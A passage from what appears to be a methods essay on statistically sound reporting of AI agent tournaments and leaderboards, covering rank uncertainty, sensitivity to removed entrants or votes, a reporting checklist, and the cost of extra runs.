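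The scoring rule also matters. B beats all three of its opponents, so it comes first both by number of pairings won and under Nash averaging.

Chance also makes the order at the top uncertain. A leads by 3.3 points, with a standard error of 4.5 and a 95% interval from −5.4 to 12.1. If an analyst resamples the games within each pairing many times, A comes first in about three quarters of the resamples and B in almost all the rest. A's share roughly estimates the chance that A truly has the highest average in this pool. That differs from the chance of winning a rerun, which was only 63% for tit for tat in the 25,000 replays of Axelrod's second tournament.

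With Holm's correction, D is last, and A, B and C could each be first, second or third. Without the correction, A would look significantly better than C (p = 0.024).

With ten times as many games and the same win rates, A's lead in the full pool would have an interval of 0.6 to 6.1 points, and B's lead without D would have one of 3.7 to 11.3. Both leads would be statistically clear, but the winner would still depend on whether D was in the pool.

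Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, removed individual results instead of entrants. They searched for the votes with the most influence on a ranking and found that dropping 0.003% of the votes (one or two in 50,000) changes the top model on Chatbot Arena. A lead that fragile is usually a near tie, which an interval on the difference would also show. The method also identifies the decisive votes, so someone can inspect them.

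### What to report

| Item | Reason | Extra games? |
|---|---|---|
| How the organiser chose the entrants | The entry list sets the weights behind every average | No |
| Full payoff table with game counts | Readers can apply their own weights | No |
| Independent unit and number of units | Related games carry less information than they seem to | No |
| Intervals for scores and ranks | Entrants with different scores may share a range of ranks | No, with enough units |
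| Chance that each entrant is truly first | The leader may be ahead by luck | No |
| Results with each entrant removed | One weak entrant can decide the winner | Usually not |
| Other opponent mixes and scoring rules | Readers may face different opponents or have different goals | Not for existing entrants |
| Model versions, prompts, tools and settings | A change in any of them makes a new entrant | No |
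| Logs and code | Others can find mistakes and try new analyses | No |
| New runs, prompts and opponents | Existing games can't show this variation | Yes |

Removing an entrant requires new games if all the entrants play at once, as in OpenRouter's battle royale, or if they learn from one game to the next, because the remaining entrants' games would have gone differently without it.

A report should state the settings that Plomecka and colleagues fix in each release of their leaderboard: the game definitions, model identifiers, prompts, scoring rules, the version of the software that reads the models' moves, and the seeds where available. It should also state the harness, since a new one raised Claude Opus 4.6 by 101 points.

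Researchers found the counting error in Danny Champion's program only because the program had survived, which shows why preserving code matters. In 2016, Knight and colleagues could not find the full original code for any well-known prisoner's dilemma tournament other than the one Champion entered.

### What it costs

The strongest objection to these standards is that more runs are expensive. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of processor time. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that it takes about nine runs per agent to detect a true 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. They accept that many academic groups will struggle to pay for that many runs.

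But almost everything in the table requires only disclosure or further analysis of games already played. Researchers can do much of the statistical work with free software, such as *evalci* (2026) for paired and clustered comparisons and *csranks* (2024) for rank intervals. A company's terms or a private set of test positions may prevent researchers from publishing logs, but the payoff table and game counts would still let readers remove or reweight opponents.

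Organisers can also spend the same money better. If a new run costs c_run and a game costs c_game, the most efficient number of games per run is

m = √[(c_run / c_game) × (σ²_game / σ²_run)]

In the earlier example, if a run uses as many resources as 100 games, this gives √(100 × 24) ≈ 49 games per run. Five runs with 200 games each use the resources of 1,500 games. Ten runs with 49 games each use about the same resources and reduce the standard error from 4.7 to 3.9 points.

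Some tournaments can play fewer games. He et al. found that a random fifth of SocialGym's episodes gives nearly the same overall ranking as the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But with ten models, five swaps between neighbours in the ranking would give the same correlation. The smaller sample therefore preserves the broad order but may not settle any close comparison.

A study that can't do more runs should report its variation without claiming more precision than it has. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran one agent three times and presented the standard deviations as descriptive, not as confidence intervals. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the average, so a standard deviation of 1.5 points would give an interval of ±3.7 points.

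Low-budget studies can still support claims about large differences. With the variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, one run per agent is enough to detect a 10-point gap on their 500 tasks, but a new study that runs each agent only once has to take its estimate of that variation from earlier work. A low-budget study can also show that an agent is capable of something, because one success is enough. A single failure is much weaker evidence that the agent is incapable. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 and 0.10 on two attempts at the same office task. A small tournament can report exactly who beat whom in its games and leave the order of close entrants unresolved.
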